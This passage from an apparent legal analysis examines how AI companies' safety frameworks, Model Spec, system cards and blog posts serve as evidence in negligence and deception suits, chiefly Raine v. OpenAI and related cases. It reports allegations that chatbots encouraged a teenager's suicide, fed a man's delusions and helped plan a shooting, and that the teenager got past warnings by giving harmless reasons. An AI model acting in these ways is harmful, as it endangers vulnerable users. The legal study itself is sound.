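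These scores suggest that a custom exists only in general terms. Twelve companies have published frameworks, and these tend to cover the same few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer with no framework would appear to depart from common practice. But the companies have little in common on the details that a negligence case would depend on. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%.

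A plaintiff could not use these results to argue that AI companies customarily appoint risk officers, but she could use Anthropic's example to argue that appointing one is feasible and cite *The T. J. Hooper* to argue that the rest of the industry has lagged. Stelling and colleagues similarly write that one company's specific commitment is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical. They also found that several companies judge their risks relative to competitors' models, which could let standards decline across the industry. After *The T. J. Hooper*, a developer could not use such a decline as a complete defence.

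The study has important limits as legal evidence. Custom consists of what companies do, but the researchers scored written frameworks and acknowledge that practice may differ. A company's testing may be more or less thorough than its framework suggests. The scoring criteria also come from older industries, so a low score does not show that a company was careless. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks and offer little guidance on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. To prove a custom on that point, a lawyer would probably need witnesses from several developers.

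### A company's own policies

Plaintiffs can argue that a company broke its own rules even without an industry custom. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns companies that plaintiffs may cite internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care. If a company advertises its commitment to best practices, a plaintiff may describe that commitment as a self-imposed duty. Och, a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, advises companies to write realistic policies and keep proof that they carry them out.

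Courts often let jurors see a defendant's own safety policies. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge should have admitted the police department's driving rules. An employer's safety rule is useful evidence because it reflects an informed judgment that a precaution is workable. An AI developer's safety framework would be useful for much the same reason.

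Hurwitz and Lu's review of federal cases includes two more examples. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy Co.* (2022), a court in Michigan treated a utility's internal standards as relevant to negligence but not decisive, and gave more weight to a legally binding condition in the company's permit. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck Corp.* (2013), a manufacturer's own documents referred to outside safety standards, which supported an inference that the company considered those standards relevant even if they did not formally apply to it. An AI developer that cites a government risk framework in its system card may face the same argument.

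Other courts have stressed the limits of such evidence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section, and the trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's employee manual tended to show what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court of Indiana ordered a new trial. The jury could consider the manual, but the instruction wrongly invited jurors to judge Wal-Mart by its own opinion of proper care instead of by an objective standard. The court wanted businesses to be able to follow best practices without turning them into legal obligations.

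New York courts go further. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after another audience member fell on her in the dark, and she relied on the opera house's own rules for its ushers. The state's highest court ruled against her, holding that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule requires more than reasonable care.

To see the reason for this caution, suppose two developers release similar chatbots. The first promises to test long conversations for two weeks but tests them for only one. The second promises nothing and does not test them. If each company's policy set its own standard of care, the first would be negligent and the second would not, even though the first took more care. Companies would also learn to promise as little as possible, a problem discussed in a later section.

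The New York rule is harder to apply to AI developers than to opera ushers. A judge must decide what reasonable care is before deciding whether a framework demands more than that, and few courts have had to do so for a frontier developer. Anthropic could cite the SaferAI scores as evidence that its framework goes beyond common practice, but a plaintiff would reply that a score of 34% does not suggest excessive caution.

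Wal-Mart wrote its manual for employees, but AI companies publish their safety frameworks partly to win the confidence of customers and governments, so it seems less unfair to hold them to what they wrote. Negligence law deals with this point mainly through a separate doctrine on voluntary undertakings.

### When a promise creates a duty

People generally have no duty to protect strangers from dangers they did not create, but they can take on such a duty voluntarily. The usual authority is the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which courts often follow. Section 323 of the second Restatement covers someone who undertakes services that he should recognise as necessary for another's protection. He may be liable for physical harm caused by his carelessness if it increased the risk or if the other person relied on him. Section 324A applies similar rules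 to harm to third parties, and also covers someone who takes over another's duty to them.

*Erie Railroad Co. v. Stewart* (1930) shows why reliance matters. The railroad kept a watchman at a crossing in Cleveland, although no law required one. He failed to give a timely warning, and a train hit a truck in which Stewart was a passenger. Stewart knew about the watchman and had relied on him, so the federal appeals court held that the railroad owed him a duty to continue the practice with reasonable care or give notice that it had stopped. A traveller who had never heard of the watchman could not have claimed that particular duty.

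An AI user who relied on a specific promise could make a similar argument. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot will alert a parent when a child talks about suicide, and a father lets his daughter use it for that reason. If the company carelessly lets the alerts fail, he has a good argument that it took on a duty to operate them properly. A father who had read the announcement and switched on the feature would be in a stronger position than one who learned of the promise only after the alerts failed.

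Most people harmed by an AI system will have difficulty proving reliance. Few users read frameworks or system cards, and a bystander may never have used the product. The alternative, proving increased risk, is often no easier. The third Restatement compares the risk with what it would have been without the undertaking, so a company that promises a test and never runs it has not necessarily increased the risk. It is also unclear whether a general promise to the public counts as an undertaking before the company starts to perform it. The second Restatement expressly left open whether a bare promise is enough.

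The rule in these sections also covers only physical harm. Hurwitz and Lu cite *In re Syngenta* (2017), in which a federal court in Kansas rejected an argument that a seed company had taken on a duty by adopting an industry policy. The plaintiffs sought compensation for purely economic losses. An AI customer who lost money because a developer ignored its framework could expect the same objection.

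In an ordinary injury case, the plaintiff may not need to prove an undertaking, because the developer already owes her a duty of care. The undertaking doctrine matters more when she claims that the company failed to rescue her or to control someone else. For example, a company may have no general duty to tell the police about a dangerous user. If it publicly promises to report credible threats, a victim might argue that it has taken on that duty, but she would still have to show that someone relied on the promise or that the company's conduct increased the danger.

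### Ramakrishnan's proposals for frontier AI

Ramakrishnan wants courts to give developers' promises more weight. Several developers have made voluntary commitments to governments, including the US government, to guard against dangerous behaviour by their models. He argues that the developers should not be able to deny that they are responsible for taking such care. He concedes that an individual victim could rarely prove that she relied on these commitments, but suggests that governments relied on them for her benefit when they held back from regulating.

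This would extend existing law, and the claim about governments is open to challenge because legislators may have declined to regulate for other reasons, such as industry lobbying or fear of falling behind China. Ramakrishnan also draws support from product liability, which he says grew partly out of the idea that sellers make implied promises about quality. Courts later expanded those promises into duties to the wider public. His proposal is more modest in one respect, because the developer would be liable only if it was careless.

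To fill gaps in negligence law, Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. For example, if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim under existing law because her loss is purely economic. He prefers this duty to a general one to prevent emotional or economic harm, which might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that users had become attached to.

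His second proposal, a malfunction doctrine, would change what plaintiffs have to prove. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, and he does. Under current negligence law, his family normally needs evidence that the developer did something careless, such as leaving out a test. Ramakrishnan would let them reach the jury by proving that the chatbot behaved in this clearly unacceptable way, although they would still have to prove that it caused the death. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour but would not have to.

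The idea resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. Many states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could recognise an AI malfunction when a model does something closely comparable to a serious human wrong, or when it violates a clear expectation of safety. A developer's published rules for its model might help establish such an expectation, though they would raise the same fairness problem as any other voluntary policy.

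Part of his reason is that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside specialists used to work there, may still own shares, or depend on the companies for access to models. A family with a strong case might therefore settle for a small sum or never sue.

The malfunction doctrine would change how both sides use safety publications. The plaintiff would no longer need a system card to get her case to a jury, although she might still want it to show that the company knew about the danger. The developer would need its test records more, because it would have to give the jury a reason not to infer carelessness. Ramakrishnan also discusses a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. That would bring US negligence law close to a due diligence defence.

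One objection is that plaintiffs would investigate less if they could win without proving exactly what went wrong, and the public would then learn less about how AI companies make decisions. Ramakrishnan replies that plaintiffs would still look for evidence of serious misconduct because it can increase damages. His examples include the allegations of rushed testing in the *Raine* case against OpenAI.

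He also gives figures to explain why he prefers negligence to strict liability for very large risks. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut the risk to 1% with a $10 million safety programme, to 0.5% with a $50 million programme or to 0.1% with a $200 million programme. Under the Hand formula, the developer should choose the most expensive programme, since even cutting the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% prevents $800 million of expected harm.

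The company's interests are different because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the $10 million programme to the $50 million one would save it only $25 million in expected damages, less than the extra $40 million cost. Under negligence, the same move could save it $50 million, because a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing. The negligence rule therefore gives it a reason to pay for the better programme and keep records proving it did.

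But these figures also show the argument's limits. Even if courts required the $200 million programme, a company that cared only about money would still choose the cheapest one and risk liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that neither form of liability can deal adequately with harms large enough to bankrupt the developer, and that governments also need to regulate in advance.

One law he suggests legislatures consider would apply when a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe that a comparable company's safety measure would plausibly have prevented. The developer could face penalties or extra damages, and its directors and officers could be personally liable. This would make rivals' precautions far more important than they are now, when a single rival's practice mainly helps to show that a precaution was feasible. Every developer would have a strong reason to read its competitors' frameworks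 and either copy their best measures or record why it had not.

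## How have private plaintiffs used companies' own documents?

Private plaintiffs have mostly used AI companies' documents to argue that a company knew about a danger and could have done more to reduce it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the most detailed example, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide rely heavily on OpenAI's Model Spec, a system card and a blog post. No court has yet decided what those documents prove.

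### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork, and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. That October, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint*. Its seven claims include strict product liability, negligence and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI disputes the complaint's central allegations.

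The family alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice before Adam died. In guidelines dated July 2022, OpenAI required its assistant to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. There, OpenAI instructed the assistant to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and "not change or quit the conversation". In the 12 February 2025 version, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

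These dates help the family with more than one claim. California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's public assurances can raise those expectations. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies this test as part of the Raines' argument. The second test compares the design's risks with its benefits. The family presents the old refusal rule as a safer design that OpenAI had already used. Under this test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

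OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) supports the family less clearly than the complaint suggests. Under its rules, the assistant still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and neither business customers nor users can override that. In one worked example, a user asks about methods, and OpenAI marks a sympathetic refusal with a helpline number as correct and an answer to the question as a violation. The instruction never to quit the conversation appears in a separate passage on mental health. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it wanted the model to refuse dangerous requests while continuing to support the person who made them.

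The 2022 rule may also have been narrower than the family says. Edelson PC describes it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted definition covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A user who says he feels hopeless is not clearly asking for such content.

The complaint is also inconsistent about the changes. One passage says OpenAI dropped the refusal rule in May 2024, while the design claim dates the same change to February 2025. This matters because Adam began using ChatGPT regularly between those dates. Another passage says the Model Spec did require ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but undermined this by telling it to assume good intentions.

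The family could make a stronger argument that OpenAI was careless to keep a chatbot talking to a suicidal teenager for hours if its safeguards became less reliable as the conversation went on. They would not need to show that OpenAI permitted dangerous answers. The rule against ending the conversation would be part of the danger even though another rule prohibited the worst replies.

The family must also connect the published rules to the model Adam used. OpenAI called its *Model Spec* (2024) a first draft and stated that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from earlier training guidelines. The document is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weak evidence of how it had trained GPT-4o. The family alleges that Adam's messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold after the February 2025 revision. That increase fits their theory,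 but it would also fit a worsening illness, and OpenAI may not have changed the model when it revised the document. Training records and expert testimony would be much better evidence of a connection between the rules and the model.

### Test results and the August blog post

The family uses the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, to challenge the testing of the older GPT-4o. Edelson PC infers from the card that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts. GPT-4o got a perfect score of 100% in the category for self-harm instructions by that method, but only 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation.

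The two scores are evidence that single-prompt tests missed a serious weakness and that a more realistic test was possible, but they do not show when OpenAI learned of the weakness. If OpenAI ran the longer tests before April 2025, the family has evidence that the company knew about the problem while Adam was using the product. If it ran them only for the launch of GPT-5, the scores mainly show what OpenAI could have discovered earlier.

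OpenAI's blog post *Helping people when they need it most* raises the same problem of timing. OpenAI published it on the day the family sued, and wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family treats this as an admission of knowledge, but the phrase doesn't establish when OpenAI learned of the problem. The complaint itself leaves open whether that was during testing or in the months after launch. Drafts of the post or the underlying test results might settle the timing.

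The family also calls OpenAI's emphasis on long conversations a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule, and alleges that ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning even at the start of a conversation. The family can use the post to prove what OpenAI knew without accepting it as a full explanation, though OpenAI's lawyers will probably point out that the family relies on the post for one purpose and dismisses it for another.

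OpenAI would want a jury to see other parts of the post, which describe referrals to crisis lines, prompts to take a break during very long sessions, and work with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. Because of the hearsay rule, the company may need witnesses to prove those facts.

### The moderation tool's accuracy figure

OpenAI has a moderation tool that classifies text by type of harmful content. The family cites the tool's published accuracy of up to 99.8% for self-harm and alleges that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Yet no system ended the conversations or alerted his parents. Edelson PC adds that OpenAI knew how to block a category of request, because ChatGPT firmly refused requests for copyrighted material.

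This argument is about feasibility, and the accuracy figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Suppose 1,000 of every million messages show a real risk of self-harm, and the tool correctly classifies 99.8% of both risky and harmless messages. It would catch 998 of the risky messages but also wrongly flag 0.2% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 1,998 messages. Two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms, so a company that ended a conversation at every flag would mostly interrupt people who were in no danger.

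The number of flags on Adam's account is much stronger evidence. At the same error rate, a user would have to send about 188,500 harmless messages to collect 377 false flags. Some users, such as someone writing a novel about suicide, could collect many more false flags than others. Even so, hundreds of flags on one teenager's account would seem to justify a further check, such as a human review. The family still has to prove breach and causation.

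### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company denied ChatGPT had caused the death and stated that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also cited risk factors that he said began several years before he used ChatGPT. An answer is a pleading, so these statements are unproven, as are the family's.

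The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that its safeguards worked at least some of the time, but they could also help the family. If ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, it must have repeatedly responded to signs of danger, and a jury may ask why OpenAI had not designed it to respond more strongly after the first few. The family also alleges that Adam could get past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

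OpenAI also blamed misuse. According to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company cited terms of use that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing safeguards. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the filing's reference to usage policies that ban using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users accept that they use the service at their sole risk.

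The ban on self-harm weakens one part of this defence, OpenAI's claim that Adam's use was "unforeseeable", because a company that bans a particular use has presumably foreseen it. The ban could still support an argument that Adam shared responsibility. The contractual defence also has to overcome California law, which generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

OpenAI's last major defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a chatbot generates. The Model Spec could weaken this defence, because the more closely OpenAI directs how ChatGPT responds, the easier it is to argue that the company helped create the response.

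OpenAI thus relied on its published documents, mainly those that set rules for users. It also cited a warning on its FAQ page against relying on the chatbot's output, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, a TechCrunch report. The company also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing. NBC's account does not mention a system card, safety framework or Model Spec among the documents OpenAI cited in its defence.

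There may be a good legal reason for leaving out the Model Spec. If OpenAI argued that its rules prohibited the responses in the complaint, it would come close to conceding that the product had departed from its intended design. Such a departure is the usual definition of a manufacturing defect, for which even a careful company can be liable. The Model Spec also creates a problem for the family. They allege that ChatGPT worked exactly as OpenAI designed it, and every clear prohibition in the document makes that harder to prove.

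The chat transcripts will probably help more than any of these documents to establish what happened. OpenAI submitted them to the court under seal, arguing that the original complaint had quoted them selectively. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

### The stage that Raine has reached

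The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued on 3 February, combined *Raine* with 11 similar suits in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a coordination judge, and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

By August the cases had a new judge, Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that he had appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs. No reported ruling has decided whether OpenAI was negligent, whether ChatGPT is a defective product or whether Section 230 applies.

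Coordinating the lawsuits makes OpenAI's documents more important. In their petition, lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs wrote that the lawsuits involved the same product, and even the same version, and that they expected the same defences in each case. A finding about how OpenAI used the Model Spec to train GPT-4o could therefore affect many families, although each would still have to prove what caused its own loss.

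In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) examined five private complaints from a single week in October, alongside eight by state attorneys general. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families in several of these cases, announced three new suits that same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Rulings in other private cases

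The most useful ruling so far is the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports that the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued over his death. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the Character.AI chatbot's output.

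Her ruling on Google deals more directly with what a company knew. The mother accused Google of helping Character.AI launch and run a chatbot that Google knew was harmful. Liability for assisting another company's wrongdoing generally requires that the defendant actually knew of it, not just that it should have known. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented the mother, the judge found that the mother had adequately alleged both Google's knowledge and its significant assistance. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested those allegations.

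In a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed a mentally ill man's delusions. OpenAI asked the federal court in San Francisco to stop the case because a similar one was pending in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, doubting that the state case would resolve everything. He rejected OpenAI's view that a Supreme Court doctrine required him to stand aside, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the killing was foreseeable or what OpenAI's public statements proved.

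The cases over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University centre on foreseeability. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The company also invoked free speech, and the widow disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The motion appears to be pending.

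A separate suit over the same shooting, the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing and knew ChatGPT could give advice on crimes and weapons. System cards can help prove such general knowledge, but not that OpenAI knew about the gunman's plans. If the court requires knowledge of the specific threat, his chats and any internal alerts will matter far more than the published tests. But if the claim is that OpenAI released an unsafe product, knowledge of the general danger may be enough.

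### How one warning can help both sides

California's strict liability rules require a manufacturer to warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered from available scientific knowledge. A company's statement that proves it knew of a danger can also be a defence, but only if the statement reached the right people before the injury and described the danger that hurt them.

OpenAI's statements in the *Raine* case meet these conditions to very different degrees.

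| Statement | Value as a warning | Value as proof of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy against self-harm | Prohibits a use without explaining how the chatbot might be dangerous | Suggests that OpenAI foresaw the use |
| FAQ advice not to rely on output | Concerns accuracy, while the family complains of emotional dependence | Shows awareness of errors in general |
| Referrals to help during chats | Reached Adam directly, but not his parents | Suggest that the system could recognise the subject |
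| Blog post of August 2025 | Came four months after his death | Acknowledges weaker safeguards in long conversations, without a date |

The referrals are the best of these warnings because they appeared when Adam needed help, but they only told him where to find it. The family wanted a warning that he might become dependent on the chatbot and that its safeguards could fail. Edelson PC argues that such a warning would have let his parents monitor or stop his use. An adequate warning would help OpenAI with the failure-to-warn claims but would not necessarily defeat the design claims, because a manufacturer generally cannot keep an unreasonably dangerous design just by describing the danger.

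System cards are poor warnings because few users read them, and a parent who did might not realise that a score for "self-harm/instructions" is about their child's safety. A short notice inside the app would work far better.

In California, a plaintiff can seek punitive damages by showing oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. When the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also link the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent, so a junior engineer's knowledge of a bad test result would not normally be enough.

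In the best-known California example, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), an appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, but its managers went ahead with production without making inexpensive fixes. The Raines similarly allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They would need evidence that senior people understood the danger to users like Adam before he died, which the August 2025 post does not prove by itself.

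Publishing a known fault makes concealment harder to prove in a claim for punitive damages, but it leaves little doubt that the company knew about the fault. The claim may then depend on how the company responded. The publication is useful evidence for the plaintiff if the company did nothing, but a company that made a serious attempt to correct the fault can argue that it did not consciously disregard the danger, even if the correction later failed.

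### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The case is only a few weeks old.

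Those warnings are strong evidence that the companies were aware of the risk. An executive who has publicly called AI a possible threat to humanity cannot easily claim that nobody at the company had thought of it. However, the nonprofits could not automatically use one company's warning as proof against the other four.

It is much less clear that the warnings prove anything unlawful. A statement that future AI could be catastrophic is a prediction, often a conditional one, and is little evidence about the safeguards on a particular model. The companies can reply that they gave the warnings because they take the risk seriously and want governments to act. They might also cite assessments that their current models pose low risk, but this reply is weaker than it would be in an injury case because the nonprofits are trying to stop the development of future models.

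The usual defence that people were warned is also weak here. A warning on a power tool protects its manufacturer partly because the buyer can choose not to use it, but someone who reads that AI might threaten humanity cannot avoid the danger by closing an account. The warnings help the companies against claims of deception, since it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger that its chief executive has discussed in public. The nonprofits therefore seem to have a better chance of showing that the companies' conduct is unfair than that it is fraudulent.

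The Unfair Competition Law, which the Raines also use, limits what the nonprofits can win. Private plaintiffs can obtain court orders and the return of money, but not compensatory or punitive damages, and they must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to respond to the practice, which may help the nonprofits get into court. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry's research. California courts sometimes decline to apply the statute when a case would require them to settle complex economic policy, and proof that the executives knew about the risk would not change that.

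### Musk v. OpenAI

The Raines also quote OpenAI's early pledges to benefit humanity, as background to their claim that the company put growth ahead of safety. Such pledges were the main subject of *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, claimed that it had betrayed its charitable mission by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to operate for profit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Oakland, California, sent the case to a jury in January 2026.

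The jury considered OpenAI's founding statements alongside diaries that Musk's lawyers had obtained in discovery. Together, these can be strong evidence, because private writing may show whether the people who made a public promise meant to keep it. But the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the founding promises were binding or whether OpenAI had broken them.

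## When do state attorneys general treat a safety claim as deception?

State attorneys general treat a safety claim as deceptive when it is likely to mislead ordinary people about something that affects their choices, even if it has harmed no one. A company is most at risk when its claim is specific enough to check and its own records contradict it. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and California sued on 16 November. Both states rely on what OpenAI has published about safety. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of either case.

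### The test for a deceptive practice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, and many states apply a similar test. A claim or omission must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC generally presumes that health and safety claims are material.

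A company can mislead people without writing anything false, because courts look at the overall impression. Suppose a developer advertises that child safety experts tested its chatbot. Suppose also that three experts spent an afternoon testing it and advised the company not to offer it to children. The advertisement is literally true, but it leads parents to believe roughly the opposite of what the experts concluded.

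If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A system card may therefore be harder to challenge as deceptive than a social media post for parents, since most people who read system cards know that a good score on one test does not prove a model is safe.

A state does not have to show that the claim injured anyone, because these laws are partly meant to stop misleading claims before they do damage. In *Office of the Attorney General v. Wyndham International* (2004), a Florida appeals court held that the state had to show the practice was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer, not that anyone had relied on it. California's attorney general can likewise sue under the Unfair Competition Law without proving the financial loss that a private plaintiff must show. Evidence of injuries can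 still help a state prove that a safety claim was false, and judges may consider the harm when they set penalties.

### Where puffery ends

Companies often reply that their statements were puffery, and judges mostly decide this by asking whether anyone could check the claim. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar Satellite Corp.* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite television company's promises of "crystal clear" pictures and CD-quality sound as puffery, but held that its claims to offer 50 channels and a seven-day programme guide were factual.

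The word "safe" can be a factual claim in some contexts. Firestone advertised that anyone who bought one of its tyres, at any price, got a safe one. The FTC found that this implied every tyre was free of defects, which no manufacturer could guarantee. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld that finding, although a survey suggested that only 10 to 15% of buyers had understood the advertisement that way.

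Firestone also claimed that one of its tyres stopped 25% quicker. The company had tests to support the figure, but had run them on only one kind of wet surface, and the court agreed with the FTC that this was not enough for such a general claim. An AI developer could make the same mistake by advertising 70% fewer harmful replies after measuring the improvement only in short English conversations.

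In a more recent example, taxi companies sued Uber for advertising that it set the strictest safety standards possible and was already the best in its class. In 2015 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss those statements as puffery. Uber had described its background checks and compared itself with taxis, so a reasonable customer could conclude that its rides were measurably safer.

By the same reasoning, "we take safety seriously" is probably harmless on its own but riskier next to a description of what the company does to make its model safe. Companies can reduce the risk by stating goals instead of present facts, or by using the hedged phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

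### Safety claims in earlier cases

California has already won a large case over safety claims under the statute it is using against OpenAI. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The company had omitted serious known risks from its instructions and brochures. The trial judge had imposed about $344 million, but the appeals court removed the part for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the sales staff said. Published documents avoid that problem of proof because their wording is on record.

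New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023, after investigators set up test accounts posing as children. The state argued that Meta publicly described its platforms as safe for young people despite warnings in its own research and from its staff about sexual exploitation and other harms. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and set civil penalties of $375 million. The law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, and the jury counted many thousands. Meta said it would appeal. A separate public nuisance claim was left to the judge.

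An attorney general may find such contradictions more easily in an AI case. New Mexico had to compare Meta's public statements with internal documents, but AI developers publish many of their bad test results. A state can therefore compare a reassuring advertisement with a worrying page in a system card before obtaining any internal emails. The company will reply that it disclosed the danger, but that reply is fairly weak if the advertisement reached millions of parents and the system card reached a few thousand specialists. A disclosure that consumers are unlikely to see generally does not correct a misleading advertisement.

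The FTC has brought several cases over claims about AI products:

- Evolv Technologies sold security scanners to schools and advertised that its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC alleged in 2024 that one scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.
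- DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.
- Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that testing had put the figure at 53% for general text.

All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's approach is still instructive, because it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. A developer that advertises thorough safety testing should therefore already have the test records. It could not rely on tests it ran after an attorney general objected.

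### Florida's case, document by document

The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) consists of the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The suit names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, and is mainly about harm to children, help for violent users and unreliable answers. Its ten counts include negligence, product liability, public nuisance and, most relevant here, deceptive practices.

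Florida's lawyers wrote that they based their allegations about public statements on personal knowledge and everything else on "information and belief". Safety publications are useful to a plaintiff because its lawyers can read them firsthand. Florida also cites the Model Spec to counter a possible argument that OpenAI's nonprofit parent does not do business in the state. It says the nonprofit publishes the rules that govern ChatGPT there.

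Florida quotes the statement on OpenAI's safety and alignment page that safety is "core to our mission" and presents it as part of a marketing campaign. The statement is weak as a representation to consumers because it describes a purpose, and a company can sincerely hold a purpose and still make a dangerous product. To prove the statement false, Florida would have to show that safety was not a priority, which is why so much of the complaint consists of former employees' criticisms of Altman.

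One of those allegations involves a number a court could check. Florida alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI and gave it only 1 to 2%. But OpenAI's July 2023 announcement promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The company could argue that it still had time to keep the promise, although it dissolved the team within a year. Florida would also have to explain why the promise mattered to someone choosing a chatbot.

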